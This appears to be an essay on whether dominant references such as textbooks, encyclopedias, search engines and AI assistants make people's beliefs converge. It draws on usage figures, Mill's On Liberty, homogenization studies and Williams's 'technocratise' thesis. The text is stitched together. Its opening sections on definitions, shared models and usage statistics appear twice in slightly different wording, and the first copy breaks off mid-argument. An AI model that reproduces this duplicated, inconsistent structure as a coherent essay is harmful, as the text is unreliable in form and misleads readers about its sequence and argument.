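# Do dominant reference works make people believe the same things, and what does that imply for AI assistants?

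## What counts as a dominant reference, and how sameness of belief is measured

A dominant reference is a source that a large share of a population consults by default and tends to trust on many questions. The school textbook is the classic example. Printed encyclopedias served this role in households that could afford them, and after 2000 Wikipedia and the first page of Google's results took over much of it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI assistants, which are chat products that use a large language model to generate answers to people's questions, have become candidates too. People have long feared, or hoped, that such a source makes its users believe the same things. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how "the same" is defined.

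The definition combines wide use, default use and trust, and plenty of sources have one or two of these without the rest. A tabloid may reach millions of readers who don't believe much of it. Doctors trust a leading medical journal, but hardly anyone else opens it. Default use is the least obvious of the features. It means that people turn to the source first, from habit or because it is already in front of them, without weighing it against others. A hundred competing histories of the French Revolution might reach as many readers in total as one set textbook, yet none of them is where everybody starts. (The words "on many questions" are there to keep out things like the train timetable, which passes every other test.)

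American television news in the 1960s came close to the full definition. The journalist Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, quotes Nielsen research from the mid-1960s showing that 90 percent of the television sets in use at the dinner hour were tuned to one of three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s the share had fallen to 75 percent. The 90 percent figure is strong evidence of wide use and of default use, since little else was on, but it doesn't measure trust and it excludes households whose sets were off.

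Dominant references also differ from one another in ways that affect what they could do to belief.

| Reference | Who chooses it | Are rival sources in view? | Does everyone get the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | A ministry, school board or teacher, on the pupil's behalf | Rarely | Yes, within an edition |
| Encyclopedia | The reader, often by way of a search engine | In footnotes, and sometimes in a passage on a dispute | Yes, in a given language at a given moment |
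| Search ranking | The reader, or whoever set the browser's default | Yes, side by side, in an order the search engine sets | Largely, with differences by place, time and user |
| Assistant | The user, an employer or a phone maker | Sometimes, as links under a single blended answer | No, each reply is new |

What matters most to researchers is whether people choose the reference themselves. Pupils don't choose their textbooks, so when a ministry replaces one, researchers can make a fairly clean comparison between the pupils just before and just after the change. Adults who choose an AI assistant may already have differed from other adults, so simply comparing users with non-users mixes the assistant's effect with the effect of whatever led people to use it.

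Assistants differ most from the older references in the last column. Every reader of a given edition of an encyclopedia gets the same article on a verse of scripture. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a user in Brazil who pasted in a verse and asked for an explanation, then brought up a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that made it hard to fulfil. By that point, according to the paper, the question was no longer about the verse.

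### Why so many people share one model

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers called weights. A company sets these weights by training the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model reply usefully to questions. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little, so a company does best to train a few models and serve them to everyone. Two people who ask the same model the same question in new chats are using identical weights. The wording of their answers will differ because the software picks words partly at random. The substance can differ too, depending on how each person phrased the question, what came earlier in the conversation, which web pages the assistant looked up, and how strongly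 it tends to agree with the user. But until users supply that kind of context, these systems "behave basically the same way for everyone", as Matthews puts it. He adds that rival companies train on very similar collections of text.

Unlike most textbooks, one model is also used across many countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

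### How many people ask assistants, and for what

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) put adoption at around a tenth of the world's adults in July 2025, when OpenAI counted some 700 million weekly users. At the same ratio, 1.2 billion users would be roughly one adult in six.

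ChatGPT's lead over other assistants has shrunk. The data firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent (Fortune, 2026). Their combined share fell from about 84 percent to about 70, so the market is less concentrated than before, but two companies still hold most of it.

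People still use search engines more than ChatGPT. Adam Fry, an OpenAI executive, said in an interview that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" are now roughly one-fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). The ratio is uncertain. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) explains that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and notes that traffic data differ from OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's count also leaves out questions ChatGPT answers from its weights alone, which matter just as much here. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put Google at about 14 billion searches a day in 2025. A fifth of that is nearly 3 billion, more than the 2.5 billion daily prompts of every kind that ChatGPT received at the time.

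Matthews, like many others, writes that about half the time, people use ChatGPT to ask something. The figure comes from a working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, a team of OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. The paper divides messages into asking (seeking information or help with a decision), doing (having the model produce something, such as an email or code) and expressing (neither of these, mostly reflection and play). *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives 49 percent asking, 40 percent doing and 11 percent expressing. Deming, in his newsletter forklightning, puts asking at 52 percent by July 2025 and says it was even with doing a year earlier. A language model labelled each message, using the previous ten messages as context, and the team tested its labels against human judgments on a separate set of chats.

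Half is still too high an estimate of encyclopedia-like use, because "asking" includes many requests for advice. In Deming's breakdown by topic, Seeking Information, the category nearest to web search, made up 21.3 percent of messages, and about nine in ten of those were asking. Practical Guidance, which covers tutoring, health questions and how-to advice, made up 28.3 percent, and about 70 percent of those were asking. So roughly a fifth of messages resemble looking something up, and about another fifth resemble consulting a teacher or a knowledgeable friend. The look-up share rose from 14 to 24 percent in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's account of the paper.

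Asking is still the most common use of ChatGPT in most of the newer data. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that asking remains the largest category outside work, while doing dominates at work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella provide rare evidence from outside the company, using 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated from their own ChatGPT histories. Asking was the most common purpose in all four countries throughout. But among 449 longer-term users, its share fell by 10.6 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and the share of expressing rose by 13.7 points.

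I would not read that as people putting fewer questions to ChatGPT.

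## What counts as a dominant reference, and how sameness of belief is measured

A dominant reference is a source that a large share of a population consults by default and tends to trust on many questions. The school textbook is the classic example. Printed encyclopedias also served this role in households that could afford them, and after 2000 Wikipedia and the first page of Google's results took over much of that role. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI assistants, which use a large language model to answer people's questions in their own words, have become candidates too. People have long feared, or hoped, that such a source makes its users believe the same things. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "the same" means.

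The definition combines wide use, default use and trust, and plenty of sources have one or two of these without the rest. A tabloid may reach millions of readers who don't believe much of it. Doctors trust a leading medical journal, but hardly anyone else opens it. Default use is the least obvious feature. It means that people turn to the source first, from habit or because it is already in front of them, without weighing it against others. A hundred competing histories of the French Revolution might reach as many readers in total as one set textbook, yet none of them is where everybody starts. (The words "on many questions" are there to keep out things like the train timetable, which passes every other test.)

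American television news in the 1960s came close to the full definition. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Matthews quotes a history of TV news that cites Nielsen research from the mid-1960s, when 90 percent of the television sets in use at the dinner hour were showing one of three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s the share had fallen to 75 percent. These figures are strong evidence of wide use and of default use, since there was little else on, but they don't measure trust and they exclude households whose sets were off.

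Dominant references also differ from one another in ways that affect what they could do to belief.

| Reference | Who chooses it | Are rival sources in view? | Does everyone get the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | A ministry, school board or teacher, on the pupil's behalf | Rarely | Yes, within an edition |
| Encyclopedia | The reader, often by way of a search engine | In footnotes, and sometimes in a passage on a dispute | Yes, in a given language at a given moment |
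| Search ranking | The reader, or whoever set the browser's default | Yes, side by side, in an order the search engine sets | Largely, with differences by place, time and user |
| Assistant | The user, an employer or a phone maker | Sometimes, as links under a single blended answer | No, each reply is new |

Researchers can isolate a reference work's effect on belief more easily when its readers didn't choose it. Pupils don't pick their textbooks, so when a ministry replaces one, researchers can compare the pupils just before and just after the change, who should otherwise be fairly similar. Adults who choose to use an AI assistant may already have differed from other adults, so a plain comparison of users with non-users mixes the assistant's effect with the effect of whatever led people to use it.

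Assistants differ most from the older references in the last column. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a user in Brazil who pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, but also mentioned a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that made the role hard to fulfil. With those details, the question was no longer really about the verse. An encyclopedia gives every reader of the same edition the same article on the verse.

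### Why so many people share one model

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers called weights. A company sets the weights by training the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The company then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it replies usefully to questions. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little, so a company does best to train a few models and serve them to everyone.

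Two strangers who put the same question to the same model in a fresh chat therefore get answers from identical weights. The wording will differ because the software picks words partly at random. The substance can differ too, depending on how each person phrased the question, what came earlier in the conversation, which web pages the assistant looked up, and how much it tends to agree with the user. But until users supply that kind of context, Matthews says, these systems "behave basically the same way for everyone". He adds that rival companies train on very similar collections of text.

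Unlike most textbooks, a single AI model is also used across many countries and languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

### How many people ask assistants, and for what

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). An earlier paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), put adoption at around a tenth of the world's adults in July 2025, when OpenAI counted some 700 million weekly users. At the same ratio, 1.2 billion is roughly one adult in six.

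ChatGPT's lead over other assistants has shrunk. The data firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent (Fortune, 2026). Their combined share fell from about 84 percent to about 70, so the market is less concentrated than before, but two companies still hold most of it.

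People still use search more than ChatGPT. Adam Fry, an OpenAI executive, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" now run at roughly one-fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). The ratio is uncertain, because OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and traffic data give a different picture (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). The count also leaves out every question ChatGPT answers from its weights alone, and those matter just as much here. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put Google at about 14 billion searches a day in 2025. A fifth of that is nearly 3 billion, more than the 2.5 billion prompts of every kind that ChatGPT was receiving daily at the time.

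Matthews writes that people use ChatGPT to ask something about half the time. The figure comes from a working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, a team of OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. They sorted messages into asking (seeking information or help with a decision), doing (having the model produce something, such as an email or code) and expressing (neither, mostly reflection and play). *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives 49 percent asking, 40 percent doing and 11 percent expressing. Deming reports in his newsletter, forklightning, that asking made up 52 percent of messages by July 2025, whereas a year earlier asking and doing were equally common. A language model labelled each message, using the ten before it as context, and the team checked its labels against human judgments on a separate set of chats.

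"Half" is still too high an estimate of encyclopedia-like use, because "asking" includes many requests for advice. In Deming's breakdown by topic, Seeking Information, the category nearest to web search, made up 21.3 percent of messages, and about nine in ten of those were asking. Practical Guidance, which covers tutoring, health questions and how-to advice, made up 28.3 percent, and about 70 percent of those were asking. So roughly a fifth of messages resemble looking something up, and about as many resemble consulting a teacher or a knowledgeable friend. The look-up share rose from 14 to 24 percent in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's account of the paper.

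Asking still leads in newer data, though its share has fallen among some users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that asking is still the largest category outside work, while doing dominates at work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, working outside OpenAI, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to share their ChatGPT histories. Asking was the most common purpose in all four countries throughout, but among 449 longer-term users its share fell by 10.6 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, while the share of expressing rose by 13.7 points.

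That doesn't necessarily mean people asked fewer questions. One of the two researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations in full, and nearly all of them combined something personal with a request for information, advice or help with a task. The donors were online micro-workers, many of them students, so the percentages apply to that group rather than to the populations of the four countries.

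People use assistants widely, and turn to them by default for a growing minority of questions. Usage logs can't show whether people trust the answers because, as Matthews concedes, asking a model something doesn't imply deferring to its answer.

### Four things that "sameness" can refer to

Arguments about shared sources often fail to distinguish the range of claims a source offers, what people consult, what they believe, and whether their errors coincide. Suppose everyone in a country reads the same encyclopedia article about a historical famine and nothing else. The article reports three historians' estimates of one, two and three million deaths. Consultation is completely uniform, but the range of claims on offer is still fairly wide. Readers might each settle on the estimate that suits their politics, which would leave their beliefs as spread out as before. And if all three historians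 relied on the same faulty census, which missed half the dead, every reader would be wrong in the same direction, however much they disagreed.

People who read different publications can also end up with the same belief. For example, ten people might read ten different newspapers that all print the same agency report.

Correlated error is the tendency of different people or systems to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is the easiest of the four to miss because accuracy scores don't reveal it. If two people each get eight questions right on a ten-question quiz, they may have given the same wrong answers to the same two questions, or they may have missed different ones. Their scores are the same either way, but each could correct the other only if they missed different questions. Coinciding errors therefore limit what a group gains by pooling its judgments.

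Each of the four needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can count the claims in a set of answers to learn what a source offers, and use browsing records to learn what people consult. Measuring belief requires a survey or an experiment, and measuring correlated error requires questions with known answers. A result about one doesn't support a conclusion about another without further argument. For instance, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that feedback loops between people and AI can narrow the "epistemic space" both draw from, and they hold that this already drives homogenization. That narrowing concerns what sources offer, and how far people's beliefs narrow with it is a separate question.

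### Common shift and convergence

Even if we consider only belief, a common shift is easy to confuse with convergence. In a common shift, everyone's belief moves in the same direction, which changes the average but doesn't necessarily bring people closer together. Convergence, also called homogenization, is a decrease in the spread of beliefs across people, whether or not the average changes.

Suppose five people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 10, and they start at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so the standard deviation is 2.

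| What happens | The five beliefs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All move up by 1 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 |
| All move halfway toward 6 | 4, 5, 5.5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| The lowest two move down by 1, the rest halfway toward 6 | 1, 3, 5.5, 6, 7 | 4.5 | about 2.2 |
| Two camps form | 3, 3, 5, 7, 7 | 5 | about 1.8 |

If all five people move up by 1, the source has changed everyone's belief without making their beliefs more alike, which is a pure common shift. If all five move halfway toward 6, the standard deviation halves, which is convergence. The mean also rises, even though the person at 8 moves down to 7 and the person at 6 stays put.

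The halving follows from a general rule. If a reference supports position *r*, and everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way from their own belief *x* to *r*, each new belief is (1 − *w*)*x* + *wr*. Because *wr* is the same for everyone, it doesn't affect the spread, and the standard deviation of beliefs is multiplied by 1 − *w*. This factor doesn't depend on *r*, so a badly wrong reference produces as much convergence as a correct one if people trust both equally.

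That proviso matters in the fourth row, where the two people furthest below the reference distrust it enough to move away. The group ends up more spread out than it began, even though a majority either moved toward the reference or already agreed with it. In the fifth row, the standard deviation has fallen slightly, so by definition the group has converged, yet four of its five members now sit in two opposed clusters. A careful researcher therefore looks at the whole distribution as well as the standard deviation. Many persuasion experiments report only a change in the average, which isn't enough to distinguish the second row from the third.

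### Individual and collective diversity

Counting sources or claims instead of beliefs can mislead in a similar way. Individual diversity, the number of different sources or claims one person encounters, can rise while collective diversity, the number the whole population encounters, falls. Suppose ten readers each use a different source. If a new service gives all ten the same three sources and they drop their old ones, individual diversity rises from 1 to 3 while collective diversity falls from 10 to 3.

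Each of the ten readers could truthfully say they used more sources than before. They wouldn't notice the loss in their own reading, because each of the seven or more sources that vanished was one that nine of them had never seen. An honest user survey and an honest audit of the information supply can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Raw counts can also mislead, because a population may still encounter ten sources while doing nearly all of its reading in one.

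## The view that dominant references narrow what people believe

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the state should make sure every child gets an education but should mostly leave others to provide it. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He thought that whoever held power, whether a monarch, a priesthood or the majority of the day, would choose the mould, and that the danger would grow as the schools became more effective. He would normally accept state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones. He wanted public examinations to keep to facts and, on disputed subjects, to ask only who holds which opinion and on what grounds.

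Mill saw the same thing happening outside the schools. People of different ranks and trades had once lived in practically different worlds, but now they "read the same things, listen to the same things". He was describing people becoming more alike, not just changing in the same direction, though his evidence was little more than his own impressions and a similar remark by Tocqueville about the French.

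Mill gave four reasons for wanting dissent. An unpopular opinion may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the popular opinion lacks, which Mill thought was the most common case. If the popular opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it disputed come to hold it as a prejudice and can't answer even a superficial objection. Eventually they may also forget what it means. His example was the ordinary Christian of his day, who sincerely praised the maxims of the New Testament but judged his own conduct by the customs of his class.

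Mill was writing mostly against laws and social pressures that silence people, which reference works don't do. His worry about losing a true opinion, or part of one, therefore applies to a reference work only to the extent that readers never find what it leaves out. His worry about prejudice applies more directly, because it depends only on readers not meeting an opponent, whatever the reason. Mill observed that a person who learns everything from teachers or books "is under no compulsion to hear both sides". He also thought a fair summary of the other side was not enough. He wanted people to hear it from someone who believed it and would defend it in earnest, which neither an encyclopedia nor an assistant listing the arguments for and against can offer.

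### The modern versions

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, apply Mill's argument to AI. They are concerned with variety in language, perspective and reasoning. As an example of variety in reasoning, they note that Menominee children in North America often group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological kind. They grant that schools, books and search engines can also make people more alike, but readers have to fit what a book teaches to what they already know and apply it later, and different readers do this differently. An assistant can supply the finished argument, including its wording. Sourati and colleagues conclude that wide use of assistants could standardize how people justify their beliefs as well as what information they have.

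That claim goes further than the experiments Sourati and colleagues cite can support. In one, people wrote about social media with help from a model that researchers had set up to favour it or to oppose it. The writers tended to echo the model's stance, and their own opinions shifted in a later survey. So a writing assistant can move opinion, but people given opposing models would tend to move in opposite directions rather than converge. In other experiments, people who had ChatGPT's help with creative tasks produced more detailed ideas, which also resembled one another's more. This is convergence, but only in the ideas people produced during a single task. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of how people's reasoning changes, and that some standardization is useful because it makes coordination easier.

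Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, make a narrower argument, about science. They fear that AI tools will favour the research questions those tools handle well, producing a "monoculture of knowing". Like planting a single crop, this would be more efficient but riskier, since one pest can destroy the whole field. They cite a precedent that didn't involve AI. When social scientists moved their studies online, they came to rely more on asking people about themselves and less on observing behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online, and this happened without anyone having to decide that behaviour mattered less. Researchers in a monoculture may not notice the narrowing either, since they can mistake the hypotheses their tools can test for all the hypotheses there are.

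*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends the worry to knowledge in general, warning of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of framing problems and evaluating evidence. An epistemic monoculture exists when most people depend on sources that share the same errors and omissions. Shared methods can lead to this, because people who investigate questions in the same way tend to miss the same things.

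Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, explain why a model trained on an enormous body of writing might lose the unusual parts of it. They compare large models to market prices and government statistics, which are "lossy" summaries. A price reduces a mass of detail about mines, harvests and factories to one number that buyers can act on without knowing the detail, but nobody can recover the detail from the number. The lost detail can matter a great deal, as it did before the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to instabilities building up in the housing market. Developers train language models to reproduce text well on average, so the models tend to be most accurate about situations common in the training text and least accurate about rare or new ones.

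Farrell and colleagues do not go as far as predicting that models will make culture more uniform. They contrast the sociologist Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would have a deadening, homogenizing effect with Mill's hope that trade would expose people to other ways of life. Large models might likewise help people draw on many perspectives, for instance if designers had models with different outlooks debate one another.

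### The mechanism, step by step

Put together, these arguments describe a process with five steps. Suppose an encyclopedia's editors commission an article on the causes of a nineteenth-century war.

1. The editors select. They give ten paragraphs to diplomacy and leave out a regional historian's argument about grain prices.
2. The framing settles what seems relevant. Readers come away wondering which statesman blundered, and grain doesn't occur to them.
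3. Readers stop looking elsewhere. The article has answered their question, so they never open the regional historian's book.
4. Writers repeat the account. A journalist preparing an anniversary piece relies on the article, and so does a novelist.
5. The next edition draws on what those writers produced. Its editors find diplomacy everywhere and grain nowhere, which seems to confirm the original choice.

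Selection, framing and readers looking no further are enough to narrow belief once. Repetition and relearning would narrow it further with each new edition, or with each new model trained on text that earlier models helped write.

No source can include everything, but researchers can test whether a source's selection favours sites that are already prominent. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search pointed to the thousand most-visited websites significantly more often than traditional search did, and to less-visited ones significantly less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) looked at the sites that American households went on to visit. Across all households combined, visits from ChatGPT were spread more evenly over websites than visits from Google. Individual households showed no such difference, which suggests that different households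 went to different sites. The two papers' results are compatible because people open only a few of the links an assistant shows them.

The evidence on framing is indirect. The social media experiment shows that a deliberately slanted assistant can change how people write and what they report thinking. The claim that the ordinary, unplanned framing of a reference work has a similar effect is mostly an inference.

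Researchers have much more data on whether people stop consulting alternatives. Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1 percent of visits. These figures are observational, so part of the gap may exist because Overviews appear on questions that don't require a click.

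Shi and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. That comparison is rough, since many people use ChatGPT to draft emails or fix code. The change in households' use of ordinary search engines after they took up ChatGPT is more telling. Their searches rose briefly, then fell by about 39 percent of their earlier average by weeks 20 to 30. Households chose when to start, though, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. The researchers therefore also looked at what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on 5 February 2025, a date that households did not choose. Among existing users, they detected no overall change in conventional searching, but households that had searched little beforehand cut their searches by about 36 percent.

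However, an answer at the top of the page doesn't necessarily end the search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. Some saw the usual list of articles, and others saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Readers who got AI answers clicked on the ordinary results less often, but they searched 29 percent more and read 6 percent more from articles overall. Because all the articles came from the Post, the experiment can't show whether people consult rival publishers less.

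There is good evidence for repetition in style, since a large study of writing found that texts become more alike after a language model polishes them. It is less clear whether writers also pass on the same claims and omissions. On relearning, Sourati and colleagues cite work in which models trained on other models' text produced less varied language. Andrew Peterson has used a mathematical model of "knowledge collapse" to work out how this could narrow what people can easily learn, generation after generation, but the narrowing is still a prediction. *The Rise of AI Search* suggests another possible cause. If fewer readers visit the sites that AI search draws on, publishers have less reason to produce new reporting for the next model to learn from.

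### Narrowing the agenda without changing opinions

A source can also narrow what people think about without changing their opinions. Suppose the residents of a town disagree about its schools, its water supply and its buses, and the only local newspaper writes only about buses. A year later, their opinions on each issue may be unchanged, so a survey of those opinions would find no convergence. But if pollsters asked residents to name the town's most important problem, far more than before might say buses. Candidates would then campaign on buses, and problems with the water supply would go unfixed.

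This is agenda-setting, which Lee and colleagues credit to the communication researchers McCombs and Shaw (1972). An assistant has less control over the agenda than a newspaper's front page does, because it mostly answers questions that users bring. It could still affect which considerations come to mind and which question seems natural to ask next.

The move to online questionnaires that Messeri and Crockett describe is agenda-setting in science, and there is some quantitative evidence that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million natural science papers. They used a model to map papers by topic and found that batches of AI papers covered an area 4.63 percent smaller than batches of other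 papers did. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so each had good reason to keep using it. AI use was heaviest in areas with plentiful data.

These findings mostly concern older machine-learning methods, not assistants, and researchers chose for themselves whether to use those methods. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so a narrower AI literature needn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed.

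The Washington Post experiment is evidence against the idea that AI answers narrow the agenda. Lee and colleagues calculated an "effective number of topics", roughly the number of equally popular topics that would produce the same spread of reading. This number rose from 4.58 with ordinary search to 5.55 with AI answers for the average reader, and from 44.4 to 46.4 for the whole readership. The ten most popular topics fell from 41.1 to 36.7 percent of everything the readership consumed. Readers still consumed 69 percent more on the most widely read topics because their total consumption grew so much, so they had more reading in common even though they read more widely.

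Part of this result depends on how the researchers counted. They counted an AI answer as read once it appeared on the page and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics per reader no longer differed significantly between the groups, though reading across the whole readership was still less concentrated.

### What if the shared claims are true?

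If a reference work persuades everyone of something true, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, it is hard to see what anyone has lost. Mill accepted much of this. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and he thought human well-being could almost be measured by how many important truths were no longer disputed. In mathematics, he said, all the argument is on one side. But he thought that even when there is no error to correct, people lose the practice of defending what they believe. He called this "no trifling drawback", though not enough to outweigh the benefit, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for a real opponent, as Socrates' questioning had once been.

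His main reply was that nobody can tell in advance which shared claims are true. Every age has been sure of opinions that later ages found absurd. Messeri and Crockett give an example from science. When most scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their common outlook for a neutral one, and scholars could see the mistake only after people from other backgrounds had joined.

Suppose a reference is right about 95 of 100 disputed claims, and each of its readers would have been right about 70 without it. Every reader does better by accepting all of it. But then they are all wrong about the other five claims, and none of them holds a different view that might draw attention to the mistakes. They can't doubt only those five, because they don't know which ones they are.

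This is a good argument for keeping dissenting views available, but it doesn't show that diversity of belief is valuable in itself. Mill's test of a well-founded belief was a standing invitation to prove it wrong. A belief could pass this test even if ninety-nine people in a hundred shared it, as long as the other person could publish an objection and the rest had a fair chance of finding it. The harm a dominant reference does would then depend largely on whether its editors, or a model's developers, hear about objections and act on the good ones.

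## The view that convergence on references is mostly convergence on knowledge

Some writers who expect assistants to make people's beliefs more alike welcome this. They think people will mostly come to agree on things that are true, or that experts at least have good reason to believe, and that this could undo some of the fragmentation they blame on social media. They see the convergence Mill feared as largely the result of people learning things.

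Matthews gave the idea a simple vocabulary in January 2026. He calls a communication technology diverging if it pulls people's pictures of reality apart, usually by giving them more varied accounts than they had before. A converging technology makes what people encounter more uniform and leaves them with a more shared picture. The printing press is his classic diverging technology. It let Protestants spread their ideas on a scale that earlier heretics never managed, and it let scholars put texts side by side and notice that they disagreed. Social media is his modern example. He classes language models as converging, along with the network television of the 1950s to the 1990s. (Both definitions run together what people encounter and what they believe.)

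His opening example comes from X. In January 2026 a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Elon Musk wrote that she had tried to run people over. Users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own company, whether the video supported his claim, and Grok answered that it didn't. Matthews notes that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

That is one anecdote, about a chatbot that had called itself "MechaHitler" the previous July. Renault and colleagues studied the same habit more broadly, counting 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (2026) gives their results for 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers also rated. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent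 of the time. So Grok did about as well as another fact-checker would have. But two professionals rating the same post disagreed about four times in ten, so there is less expert agreement to converge on than optimists might hope.

The blogger Noah Smith, in an article republished in Asia Times, quotes an earlier version of the paper in which the comparison was less favorable. In that version, the bot that replied to people on X agreed with fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, significantly less than the 64.0 percent of the time that fact-checkers agreed with each other. Only the versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its developer interface did about as well as the fact-checkers. The paper also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading the chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other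 studies.

### Williams and the intelligence bureaus

The British philosopher Dan Williams makes a more specific claim about where beliefs will converge. He says that social media democratised information and that language models "technocratise" it. Matthews quoted the phrase in January, before Williams set out the full argument in an essay of 3 March 2026, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Williams writes that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after years in which social media had moved it toward the beliefs and biases of the masses (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

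Experts have always been available in some form, so Williams needs to explain why people would listen to them now. He argues that an assistant can answer a person's specific doubts for as long as they keep asking, and that it does so politely, whereas human experts can be partisan, condescending or annoying. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that most of these conversations are private, so people can admit a mistake without losing face. It cites a 2024 experiment in which believers in conspiracy theories durably revised their views after debating a chatbot.

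On ordinary political facts, the advantage over older references looks smaller. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports British research whose main result is in its title. If assistants spread knowledge better than search engines, they may do so by reaching people who wouldn't have searched. Assistants were reaching few such people at the time. In a survey of 2,499 adults in the days after the July 2024 general election, 9 percent said they had used chatbots for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54 percent for television.

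Williams links this to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that the modern world had become too large for anyone to understand first-hand. Lippmann proposed "intelligence bureaus", whose staff would use scientific methods to assemble facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. According to a summary of the essay on the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams thinks Western countries partly followed this plan after 1945, as they expanded their civil services and science agencies and as journalism became a profession. In this account, social media then broke the arrangement, and profit-seeking companies are now restoring it with chatbots.

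The comparison only partly fits, because Lippmann's bureaus were meant to gather facts as well as explain them. A bureau could send someone to count the unemployed in a town, whereas an assistant mostly depends on someone else having counted and recorded them. Vox points out that chatbots are already drawing revenue away from news organisations, which gather some of the facts assistants rely on.

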